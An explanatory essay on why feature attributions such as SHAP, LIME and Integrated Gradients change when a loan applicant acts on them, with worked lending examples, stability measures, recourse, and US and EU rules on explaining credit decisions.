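# Why feature attributions change under feasible actions, and what stable explanations require of a model

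## Attributions, feasible actions and what it means for an explanation to change

A feature attribution is a list of scores for a single prediction of a machine-learning model, one for each input feature (income, savings, age and so on). Each score represents how much that feature mattered to the prediction. Many accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to read directly, and attributions are a popular substitute. Engineers use them to find bugs, and companies use them to explain decisions to the people affected.

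Lending is the standard example. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the rejection. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that companies typically comply by computing attribution scores and listing the top-scoring features in a letter. An applicant may well read the letter as advice and, if savings heads the list, save more. When the lender's software computes a new list from her changed inputs, savings may no longer appear on it, and income, which she did not change, may have a higher score than before. Such changes are sometimes correct, but they can also be a sign that the first list was a poor guide.

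### Four ways to score a feature

The model $f$ takes a person's features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and outputs $f(x)$, such as a credit score. The lender approves everyone whose score reaches some threshold.

The simplest attribution is a slope. The gradient of $f$ at $x$ collects, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes a little:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x), \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(x)\right).$$

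A gradient entry of 2 for savings means that a small increase in savings raises the output by about twice as much. But the slope at one point can miss changes in the output further away. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the feature's gradient attribution is 0, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at $x = 0$, and no other feature could account for the difference.

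Their remedy is Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a straight line that runs to $x$ from a reference input $b$, the background (they call it the baseline):

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The score for feature $j$ is the difference between the person's value and the background value, multiplied by the average slope for $j$ along the straight line between them. In the one-feature example, with a background of 0, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, so the feature gets its full credit of 1. This method and the plain gradient are both gradient attributions, meaning that they compute scores from slopes. Other paths than the straight line divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom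 and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide new sets of axioms that only this method satisfies.

LIME needs no slopes at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to draw random variations of the input, query the model on each one, and fit a simple model $g$ to the answers, with more weight on variations close to $x$:

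$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\pi_x$ is the closeness weight, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the weighted samples, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated explanations. When $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the scores, so a LIME score is roughly the slope of the best linear approximation to the model near this person. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to this person, there may be no good linear approximation, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

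SHAP comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. Let $N$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ have the person's values and the others have background values. The SHAP value of feature $j$ is

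$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the output when feature $j$ switches from its background value to the person's value, after the features in $S$ have switched. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. A SHAP value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders of switching the features. Lundberg and Lee instead define $v$ as the average prediction given the known features, which they approximate by replacing the other features with background values, assuming that features are independent. When features are correlated, the conditional average and the replacement method give different scores.

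SHAP and Integrated Gradients can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with background $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller feature, which sets the output, while SHAP gives half to each. They call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

What the two methods do share is a bookkeeping property, completeness:

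$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j(x) = f(x) - f(b).$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the person's prediction, $f(x)$, and the background prediction, $f(b)$. This property is called completeness. It holds for SHAP because switching the features one at a time leads from $f(b)$ to $f(x)$ in any order, so the contributions add up to the difference in every order, and so do their averages across orders. For Integrated Gradients, it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If the background is a sample of people, $f(b)$ becomes the average prediction over the sample. The plain gradient is not complete, and LIME's usual settings do not guarantee completeness.

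This equation needs its background term, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof. If a model outputs 5 for everybody, no feature affects the output and every score should be 0, but without a background term the scores would have to add up to 5. The choice of background also matters a good deal in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the model $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. For the same model and prediction, Integrated Gradients gives scores of one half each with a background of $(0, 0)$, but 0 and 1 with a background of $(1, 0)$.

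### What a person can do

None of these formulas contains any information about which changes a person could make. A feasible action is a change to the input that is really open to her. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, write an action as a vector $a$ that moves the person from $x$ to $x + a$, and they collect the available actions in an action set $A(x)$. In practice this set is a list of constraints. Nobody can get younger. People can gain a PhD but cannot lose one. Someone who becomes married stops being single. Some actions drag other features along with them: two more years of account history make the applicant two years older, although age was never hers to choose. Doing nothing is always in the set. The reachable set is then everything she can arrive at:

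$$R_A(x) = \{x + a : a \in A(x)\}.$$

In a small lending example from Cheon and colleagues, a model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. She can pay off loans and find a guarantor, but she can't change her age. Her reachable set therefore has eight points, including her current one: zero to three loans, each with or without a guarantor. The model approves six of them. With a guarantor, it approves her at any of these loan counts. Without one, it approves her if she has two loans or none, and rejects her if she has three or one. The rejection at one loan is odd, but a fitted model can have gaps like that.

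Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the outcome she wants "from a fixed model". The 24-year-old has recourse because some points in her reachable set lead to approval. If the model had rejected all eight points, even a letter that gave accurate reasons could not have helped her. A reachable set is only as realistic as its constraints. If it encodes only the limits that apply to everybody, it will include points that a particular person can't reach, such as one that requires a guarantor when she knows nobody who would sign.

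### One applicant, two models

An example with two features can be computed by hand. An applicant has savings $s = 1$ and income $i = 3$, in the lender's units. The background is a single other applicant, with savings of 3 and income of 4. The action raises the first applicant's savings from 1 to 3 and leaves income unchanged. One model adds the features, $2s + i$, and another multiplies them, $s \times i$. With either model, the lender approves at 8 or above.

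| Model | Savings, income | Prediction | Gradient | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2s + i$, before | 1, 3 | 5 | (2, 1) | (−4, −1) |
| $2s + i$, after | 3, 3 | 9 | (2, 1) | (0, −1) |
| $s \times i$, before | 1, 3 | 3 | (3, 1) | (−7, −2) |
| $s \times i$, after | 3, 3 | 9 | (3, 3) | (0, −3) |

The action succeeds under both models. The linear model's gradient is its pair of coefficients, so it is $(2, 1)$ at every point. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, each SHAP value is the coefficient times the person's distance from the background average. The SHAP value for savings goes from $2 \times (1 - 3) = -4$ to 0, because the applicant's savings now equal the background average. The SHAP value for income stays at $1 \times (3 - 4) = -1$.

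In the product model, the contributions depend on which feature switches first. The background prediction is $3 \times 4 = 12$. If savings switches first, the output falls from 12 to 4 and then, when income switches, from 4 to 3, so savings contributes −8 and income −1. If income switches first, the output falls from 12 to 9 and then to 3, so income contributes −3 and savings −6. Averaging the two orders gives −7 for savings and −2 for income. After the action, savings equals its background value, so it scores 0. Income switches from 4 to 3 while savings is 3, so it scores −3. Integrated Gradients happens to give the same numbers as SHAP in all four rows.

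So income's score got worse, from −2 to −3, although her income did not move. To see why, rewrite the product around the background:

$$s \times i = 12 + 4(s - 3) + 3(i - 4) + (s - 3)(i - 4).$$

For the applicant before the action, the last three terms are −8, −3 and +2. The +2 is the joint term for savings and income, and SHAP splits it evenly between them, which turns −8 into −7 and −3 into −2. Once savings reaches 3, the joint term is zero, so income loses its half share and its score falls back to −3. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) and *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) show that Shapley values are always linear combinations of the terms of such a decomposition. A model without interactions has no joint terms, so acting on savings changes income's score here only because the two features interact. The SHAP values do not show how the features interact.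 *InstaSHAP* (2025) includes a proof that SHAP values cannot distinguish features that reinforce each other from features that duplicate each other.

The gradient of the product model changes differently under the same action. The slope for savings is the income level and the slope for income is the savings level, so the gradient moves from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 3)$. The slope for savings stays the same and the slope for income triples, whereas the SHAP value for savings goes to zero and the one for income becomes somewhat worse. Both methods are correct, because an extra unit of income now adds three times as much to the model's output, and savings no longer separates this applicant from the background.

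### What completeness forces

The SHAP columns of the table follow a rule that takes two lines to derive. Let $x'$ be the applicant's input after the action. If the attribution is complete and the background stays the same, then

$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - f(b) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \phi_j(x') = f(x') - f(b).$$

Subtract the first equation from the second and the background cancels:

$$\sum_j \big[\phi_j(x') - \phi_j(x)\big] = f(x') - f(x).$$

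The changes in the scores add up to the change in the prediction. In the linear model, $4 + 0 = 9 - 5$, and in the product model, $7 - 1 = 9 - 3$.

An action succeeds when it raises the prediction from below the threshold to at least the threshold. The right-hand side is then positive, so at least one score must change. Under the product model, our applicant starts at 3 and needs 8. Any action that wins her the loan must raise the sum of her two scores by at least 5, so at least one of them must change by 2.5 or more. A complete attribution therefore can't stay exactly constant over all of a person's feasible actions unless that person has no recourse. This doesn't settle how much change is tolerable, since someone who starts at 7.9 needs the sum to rise by only 0.1.

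The identity constrains only the sum of the scores, so individual scores can change a lot while the prediction stays the same. Another applicant with savings of 3 and income of 1 also gets a prediction of 3 from the product model, but her SHAP values are 0 and −9, compared with −7 and −2 for the first applicant. The identity also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which stayed at $(2, 1)$ in the linear model while the prediction rose from 5 to 9. I wouldn't count this stability in the gradient's favour, since the gradient measures the model's slope, which the action didn't change.

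The background has to stay fixed too. A lender that recomputes it every month from recent applicants will change the scores of people who did nothing. A lender could also use the applicant's own earlier input as the background, so that the scores explain the rise from 3 to 9. In the product model, savings then gets 6 and income gets 0. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) develops attributions like these, and in the linear case each factor receives its weight times its change. The identity also holds for newer methods, as long as they are complete. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) replaces the straight line with a path that follows causal relations among the features, and its scores still add up to the gap, apart from a numerical error that shrinks as the steps along the path get finer.

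### Three different complaints

People who object that an explanation changed after someone acted on it can mean different things, and a response to one objection often doesn't address another.

Saying that an explanation has changed may mean only that its scores are different, which is hardly a fault in itself. In the linear model, the score for savings went from −4 to 0 because the applicant closed the gap, and a method that still reported −4 would be wrong. The change becomes a serious worry when scores move more than the change in the person's situation seems to warrant, which formal measures of stability try to capture. Some of the movement may also be unrelated to the action. LIME draws random samples, so two runs on the same person can disagree. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) presents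 evidence that the uncertainty is too large to overlook. Anyone who compares LIME scores before and after an action should probably first check how much they vary between runs on the same input.

A different complaint is that the original scores predicted the action's effect badly. In the linear model they predicted it exactly, since savings scored −4 and closing the gap gained 4. In the product model savings scored −7, but closing the gap gained only 6, because income's score fell by 1 along the way. (The gradient gave the right answer here, since a slope of 3 times an increase of 2 is 6.) The errors can be much worse. Suppose the background for the 24-year-old with three loans is someone of the same age with no loans and no guarantor, whom the model approves. Only the loans differ, so completeness assigns the whole difference in output to loans, and the guarantor scores 0. She might conclude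 that fewer loans are better and that a guarantor is irrelevant. But paying off two of the three loans would leave her rejected, while a guarantor would have got her approved straight away.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general hazard for methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Raising a feature with a positive score need not raise the output, and the output may still be sensitive to a feature with a zero score. They trace this partly to completeness, which ties the scores to a background that may be far from the applicant, while she wants to know what happens near her own feature values. Cheon and colleagues add that attribution methods ignore which features a person can change, and they call the result "reasons without recourse".

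This complaint is separate from the one about scores that differ. The linear model's scores changed, yet they predicted the gain perfectly. Conversely, if a model uses only age, an applicant's SHAP values will stay the same however much she saves, but they won't help her.

The third possibility is that the lender refitted the model. Suppose refitting on newer data changes the model from $2s + i$ to $s + 1.5i$, with the threshold still at 8. The SHAP values of an applicant who has done nothing change from −4 and −1 to −2 and −1.5. The identity for complete attributions does not apply to this change, because it compares two inputs under one $f$. Ustun and colleagues' definition of recourse does not cover it either, because it holds the model fixed. The applicant who raised her savings to 3, which would have given her a score of 9 under the old model, now gets 7.5 and is rejected again. Her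 first letter described the old model correctly, and its advice would have worked if the lender had kept that model.

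## The case that similar people should get similar explanations

Suppose the lender doesn't change its model, and it rejects two applicants who earn the same, owe the same and have almost the same savings. One applicant's letter gives savings as the main reason for the rejection, and the other's gives the length of the account history. Both letters may describe the model accurately, yet most people would feel that something had gone wrong.

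Part of the complaint is about fairness. An institution should treat like cases alike, and that seems to apply to its reasons as much as to its decisions. If the two applicants differ too little to affect the outcome, it's hard to see why that difference should determine which reason each of them gets. Contradictory reasons are worse. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of advising one person to increase their salary to get a loan and then advising someone with a very similar profile to decrease theirs.

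The other part of the case is reliability, which matters even if nobody compares letters. The numbers in a loan application are never exact, because a savings balance depends on the day the lender looks at it and people round their income. If the main reason changes when the balance moves by a few dollars, the applicant could easily have received a different reason, so she shouldn't rely on the one she got. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, add that someone may want to use an explanation as a simple stand-in for the model on cases close to their own, which works only if the explanation holds for those cases too.

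Fairness and reliability involve different neighbours. The fairness complaint is about other applicants, including people an applicant could never become, such as someone a year younger, whereas the reliability complaint is about her own file, including the errors already in it and any changes she makes later.

### The early experiments

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to a photograph that are too small to see and leave the predicted label the same, but alter the attribution as much as possible. Their search took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most disturbed the scores, and never moved any pixel value by more than a fixed limit. They ran it on 512 ImageNet photographs that a neural network had classified correctly, using plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT. All three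 were vulnerable, although Integrated Gradients was the most robust. In one photograph, the search moved the high scores from a truck to a cloud above it, and the network still labelled the picture a truck.

The random trials are more telling than the deliberate search, which finds worst cases, because an ordinary applicant isn't trying to break her own explanation. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by the maximum amount they allowed, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average. According to the same paper, explanations tend to become more fragile as the number of inputs grows, and they were more stable for smaller images. Photographs have many more features than a loan application, so a lender with ten features should probably expect less instability.

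Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested tabular data. They trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) on standard datasets and picked 200 test points from each. They then searched a small box around each point for the neighbour whose LIME or SHAP scores differed most relative to its distance from the point. Some pairs of nearly identical inputs had considerably different explanations. They also found a photograph of a bull mastiff and a visually indistinguishable copy for which the network had nearly equal confidence (0.7308 and 0.7307), but the gradient maps looked nothing alike. Overall, LIME and SHAP were less stable than the gradient methods. In a companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), a network designed to have stable explanations was much more stable than any of these methods on the same kind of test.

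Some of the instability in the tabular results may come from the random forest, whose output jumps wherever an input crosses one of its splits. LIME's sampling noise matters too, because dividing even a small random difference between explanations by a tiny distance between inputs produces a large number. A search for the worst nearby case will tend to find such numbers, so LIME's poor results probably reflect both real sensitivity and noise.

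### Putting a number on stability

The quantity that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for is the local Lipschitz ratio. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of scores at $x$, and $\|\cdot\|$ for the length of a vector. The ratio is

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in B_r(x),\; x' \neq x} \frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|},$$

where $B_r(x)$ contains every input within a distance $r$ of the person. A ratio of 3 means that the scores move by up to three units for each unit of movement in the input. In their experiments $r$ was 0.1. For data made up of categories, where a tenth of a step has no meaning, they compared each person only with real people from the test data who were close enough.

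The applicant with savings of 1 and income of 3 raised her savings by 2. Under the product model $s \times i$, this changed her SHAP values by $+7$ for savings and $-1$ for income. That change has length $\sqrt{7^2 + 1^2} \approx 7.07$, and dividing it by the raise of 2 gives a ratio of 3.54. With income fixed at 3, her SHAP values change linearly with savings, so a raise of 0.1 gives the same ratio. (If income may change too, the worst direction gives about 3.8.) Under the linear model $2s + i$, only the SHAP value for savings changed, by 4, so the ratio is 2.

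But the linear model's scores moved exactly as much as they should have, and its ratio still isn't zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the ratio unitless and warn that no single value is ideal. With SHAP values, though, the ratio is in points of credit score per unit of savings. If the lender multiplied all its credit scores and its threshold by ten, its decisions would stay the same, but the ratio would be ten times as large.

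Relative measures deal with this by comparing proportions. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, describe three that Agarwal and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations* (2022). Each compares the relative change in the explanation with the change in the input, the model's output, or the model's internal representation of the input. Agarwal and colleagues objected that the older ratio assumes a model behaves similarly on nearby inputs, which it may not.

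A simple version of the input measure divides each change by the length of the vector it started from:

$$\frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \,/\, \|\phi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\| \,/\, \|x\|}.$$

The output measure divides by the relative change in the prediction instead. The prediction rose from 5 to 9 in the linear model (up 80%) and from 3 to 9 in the product model (up 200%). The remaining measure doesn't apply here because it requires an internal representation, which neither formula has.

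| Change from savings 1 to savings 3 | $2s + i$ | $s \times i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, change per unit of input | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, change per unit of input | 2 | 3.54 |
| SHAP, relative to the input change | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| SHAP, relative to the output change | 1.21 | 0.49 |

SHAP is more stable on the linear model by the plain ratio. It is almost equally stable on both models relative to the input, and much more stable on the product model relative to the output, because that model's prediction tripled. The SHAP scores are the same in all three comparisons, so a claim that one explanation is more stable than another means little unless we know what the change was compared with.

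It is also possible to drop the division and set a tolerance within a region. An attribution passes if

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x' \in R,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most change anyone will accept and $R$ is a region that someone has to choose. With a tolerance of 1, SHAP on the product model passes if $R$ contains only increases in savings of up to 0.28. If $R$ is everything the applicant can reach by saving up to 2 more, the scores move by 7.07 and the attribution fails. The ratio is 3.54 in both cases, and it doesn't reveal the difference.

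The recipient of a letter sees which features it lists, and perhaps whether each one counted for or against her, so she may not care about the lengths of vectors. Ghorbani and colleagues accordingly counted how many of the top features were still at the top after a change. Dhurandhar and colleagues measure signs with a score they call unidirectionality, which is 1 if every feature keeps its sign across all the explanations compared, and 0 if positive and negative signs balance out for every feature. Comparing the applicant before and after her action, the gradient gets 1 under both models, while SHAP gets only 0.75, because her savings score went from negative to zero when she closed the gap, as she had set out to do.

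### Why an action may be a large step

Most of this work is about small steps that leave the prediction roughly unchanged. Ghorbani and colleagues kept only perturbations that preserved the label. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) calls for similar explanations for "two nearby points with similar labels". An action that wins someone a loan changes the label, so it doesn't meet this condition.

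It may also be far too big. The 24-year-old from the earlier example can change only her number of loans and whether she has a guarantor, so apart from her current position, nothing in her reachable set lies within 0.1 of her. A search within that distance would therefore miss every change she could make. It could still include an applicant who is a month older or younger, a comparison that is relevant to the fairness complaint but doesn't give her a plan she can follow.

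Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose a local measure because they saw no reason for distant inputs to have the same explanation. That is sensible, but it means a good result on their test doesn't show that an explanation will stay the same after an action. The Lipschitz ratio does limit the change if it holds along the whole path. If scores never move faster than 3.54 per unit, a step of 2 can move them by at most 7.07. The score for the first applicant's savings changed by exactly that much, which is about as large as her original scores.

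### How much explanations move in practice

Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, measure how SHAP values change over larger steps that cross the decision boundary. They use DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, meaning nearby inputs that would have received the other decision. They run it with several random seeds, remove duplicates and keep the nearest few counterfactuals for each person. Then they compute SHAP values for the person and these neighbours against the same background, and record how far each feature's score shifts. They test a logistic regression, a neural network and decision trees, including boosted and bagged ensembles of trees, on four tabular datasets common in fairness research. They compare stability across groups of people within each model and look at which features drive the shifts.

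Some of that shift is unavoidable. Käsbohrer and colleagues compute SHAP on the logit, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is the logarithm of the odds and equals zero when the predicted probability $p$ is one half. If the lender approves from one half upwards and the model gives an applicant a probability of 0.2, her logit is −1.39 and every counterfactual has a logit of at least 0. Because SHAP values are complete, hers must rise by at least 1.39 in total between her current position and any counterfactual, however smooth the model is. With ten features, the average shift is at least 0.14. Someone who starts at a probability of 0.45 needs a total rise of only 0.2. So if one group of applicants tends to be further from the threshold, its explanations will look less stable, even under a logistic regression. Käsbohrer and colleagues report people's distance from the boundary next to their stability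 results, which is the right check.

One could go a step further and subtract the part that completeness forces. Adding up the sizes of the individual shifts always gives at least the change in the prediction:

$$\sum_j \big|\phi_j(x') - \phi_j(x)\big| \;\ge\; \big|f(x') - f(x)\big|.$$

In the linear savings example, both sides are 4, so the action forced the entire shift. In the product model, the shifts add up to $7 + 1 = 8$ while the prediction rose by 6, which leaves a surplus of 2. A surplus appears when some scores go up and others go down. It is an imperfect measure of instability, because a counterfactual with more savings but less income would produce a surplus in a linear model too, and scores can move between features without producing one. Still, for people who start at different distances from approval, comparing surpluses would be fairer than comparing raw shifts.

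Other changes come from the estimator. Exact SHAP values require too many model queries in most applications, so software approximates them. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept both the person and the trained model fixed and computed each SHAP explanation five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background rows, a common choice in the official tutorials. The study covers four datasets and five types of model. The explanations varied most for a transformer network on a credit-scoring dataset with 9,000 test applicants. Between two runs for the same applicant, the top three features differed 49% of the time and the top feature differed 43% of the time. For the same type of network on the other three datasets, the top three differed in 24% to 30% of comparisons. On the two small datasets, the top feature differed in only 4% to 6% of comparisons.

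These differences hardly show up in the lengths of vectors. Hwang and colleagues compared each distance with the distance that random scores would produce, and almost none exceeded that benchmark. When several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny fluctuation can reorder them. This is awkward for lenders, because a short list of top reasons depends entirely on the order.

For one applicant in a German credit dataset, the network put the probability of being a bad credit risk at 0.94. Although the prediction was not borderline, no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th, and the score for savings ranged from 0.028 to 0.065. If this applicant had saved more and then seen the savings score fall from 0.065 to 0.028, the whole fall could have been noise.

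Increasing the sample to 1,600 background rows cut disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%, but larger samples take more computation. Replacing the random rows with cluster centres made repeated runs agree much better, but on the same credit dataset, their top three features differed from those of SHAP with the full background in 78% to 90% of comparisons. This agreement between runs is of limited value, since with the smaller background, attributions are in effect measured against a different baseline. Hwang and colleagues also couldn't control all of the estimator's internal randomness, so the background rows may not explain all of the variation.

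Anyone who wants to know whether an action changed an explanation should therefore use the same background rows before and after, as Käsbohrer and colleagues do, and repeat the comparison with several backgrounds. Because explanations vary between runs, a lender could also rerun its software until it gets a convenient list of reasons, without the applicant knowing. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue on legal, philosophical and technical grounds that when the parties' interests conflict, explanations of this kind can't deliver the transparency that legislators want.

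Conti and colleagues propose a way to tell which part of a feature ranking to trust. They run an explainer 50 times on the same input, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and measure how much the distributions overlap. The result is the largest $k$ for which the top $k$ features are clearly separate from one another. In their tests, with 50 inputs from each of four datasets, SHAP usually did at least as well as LIME. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores with a random forest were nearly identical in every run. This probably doesn't contradict Hwang and colleagues, because Conti and colleagues gave the explainers the same background data. If that sample stayed fixed across runs, the main source of variation in the other study was missing. The tests are small, and they measure separation rather than accuracy, so a method that returned the same wrong ranking every time would get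 a perfect result.

### Why a faithful attribution has to change

There is a serious argument against requiring similar explanations for similar people, and Ghorbani and colleagues make its central point themselves. A gradient measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input, so after a perturbation it measures the sensitivity at a new input. Both measurements are correct. If they differ a lot, the network is fragile rather than the attribution method.

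In the product model, the applicant's slope for income rose from 1 to 3 once she had saved more. A method that kept the slope at 1 for consistency would be wrong by a factor of three. The problem is even clearer in the 24-year-old's model, with its odd rejection at one loan. An engineer or auditor would want to find that gap, and an explanation that stayed the same across it would hide it. The method that Dhurandhar and colleagues propose strongly tends to leave out features whose slope abruptly changes sign near the person. That may be prudent for an applicant who wants safe advice, but someone checking the model for faults loses information.

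An explanation method can also be stable without being accurate. A lender could average the attribution scores of all its applicants and send everybody the same list, which would be perfectly stable on every measure above but wouldn't explain why any particular applicant was rejected. Less extreme cases exist too. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explainers on logistic regression and naive Bayes, models simple enough to supply correct scores for comparison. LIME was the least stable method but the most accurate, so a lender choosing by stability alone would have rejected it. Results from two simple kinds of model are weak evidence about neural networks.

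Defenders of attributions can add that nobody designed these scores as advice. SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide a prediction relative to a background, and US lending rules require the principal reasons for a decision the lender has already made. An applicant who returns with more savings is asking for a new decision. It would be odd to require the same reasons for both decisions, especially when low savings was one of the old reasons and no longer applies.

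Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola end their paper with the same doubt, asking whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't. They say it depends on what the explanation is for. Debugging a model requires tracing everything that influenced the output, including quirks that matter for one input but not the next. But someone who wants to understand the model and the world it describes needs to know which features the model uses consistently, so the explanation should perhaps be even more stable than the model.

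This seems roughly right, but it covers fewer cases than it appears to. When an explanation changes because the prediction or the effect of a realistic step has changed, the defenders have the better argument. The bull mastiff example is harder for them to defend, because the map changed completely when the network's confidence moved by only 0.0001. The gradient accurately measured the slopes, which had changed, but a person who asks why the network sees a mastiff isn't asking about infinitely small changes to pixels. Faithfulness can't excuse the differences between reruns either, because neither the input nor the model had changed.

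Feature attributions weren't originally meant as advice, but that doesn't settle how people use the scores. Hwang and colleagues open their paper with a woman whose two explanations share none of their top three features, and ask which factors she should act on. She needs something that answers that question, even if attributions were never meant to.

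## The case that an explanation should name changes a person can make

A rejected loan applicant who asks which factors to act on wants to know which changes would get her approved. A lender could tell her by naming only features she could change to alter the decision. The case for doing so is mostly practical. She usually can't inspect the model or contest its decision, so the most useful thing she can learn from the rejection letter is how to get approved next time. It's less clear that the law requires lenders to tell her this.

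### What the law requires

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the US rules at the time. In practice, the notices that lenders send under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, contain no more than four reasons. Lenders have to give the actual reasons and can't leave out a principal one, but neither the statutes nor the regulation defines what makes a reason principal. Lenders also don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so they may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

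Official guidance that first appeared in 1985 suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and list the factors on which she falls furthest short. If the model simply adds up points, this is the same calculation as SHAP with the comparison group as the background. Lenders who take their reasons from SHAP are therefore extending an old method to more complicated models.

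The choice of comparison group can change the main reason an explanation gives. Under the linear model $2s + i$, the applicant with savings of 1 and income of 3 gets 2 points for savings and 3 for income. Suppose people who only just pass average 5 points for savings and 3.5 for income, while all applicants average 2.5 and 4.5. Compared with people who only just pass, she is 3 points short on savings and 0.5 short on income. Compared with all applicants, she is 0.5 short on savings and 1.5 short on income, so income becomes the main reason. Both comparisons identify her largest shortfalls, and fixing those may not be her easiest route to approval. As Barocas and colleagues point out, neither comparison measures her distance from the decision boundary.

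A lender could probably comply with the rules by sending a notice with four true reasons that nobody could act on. The rules aren't necessarily wrong to allow this, since an applicant arguably deserves to know what the lender held against her even if she can't do much about it. But Congress also wanted the notices to educate people, and the legislative history mentions applicants learning "where and how their credit status is deficient". Cheon and colleagues list recourse among the purposes of the notices, along with exposing discrimination and correcting errors.

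The European Union's AI Act gives people a newer right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the current text of *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The right covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes.

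Formally, this right already applies. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the Act's amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the main duties for them. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The Omnibus doesn't amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

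It is unclear whether a borrower could enforce Article 86 before December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is high-risk until the classification rules apply. The borrower could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed it but didn't. The Omnibus also limits what the Act requires for high-risk systems that were in service before the postponed rules apply. Read literally, only the Act's prohibitions cover such a system unless its design later changes significantly. A private lender that keeps an old system might therefore not owe anyone an Article 86 explanation, even after 2027.

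Many borrowers may not need Article 86, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European federation of consumer groups, discusses the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An algorithm had judged a woman financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract, and the company refused to explain the result, partly to protect its trade secrets. The court held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gave her a right to an explanation of how the company had arrived at her profile.

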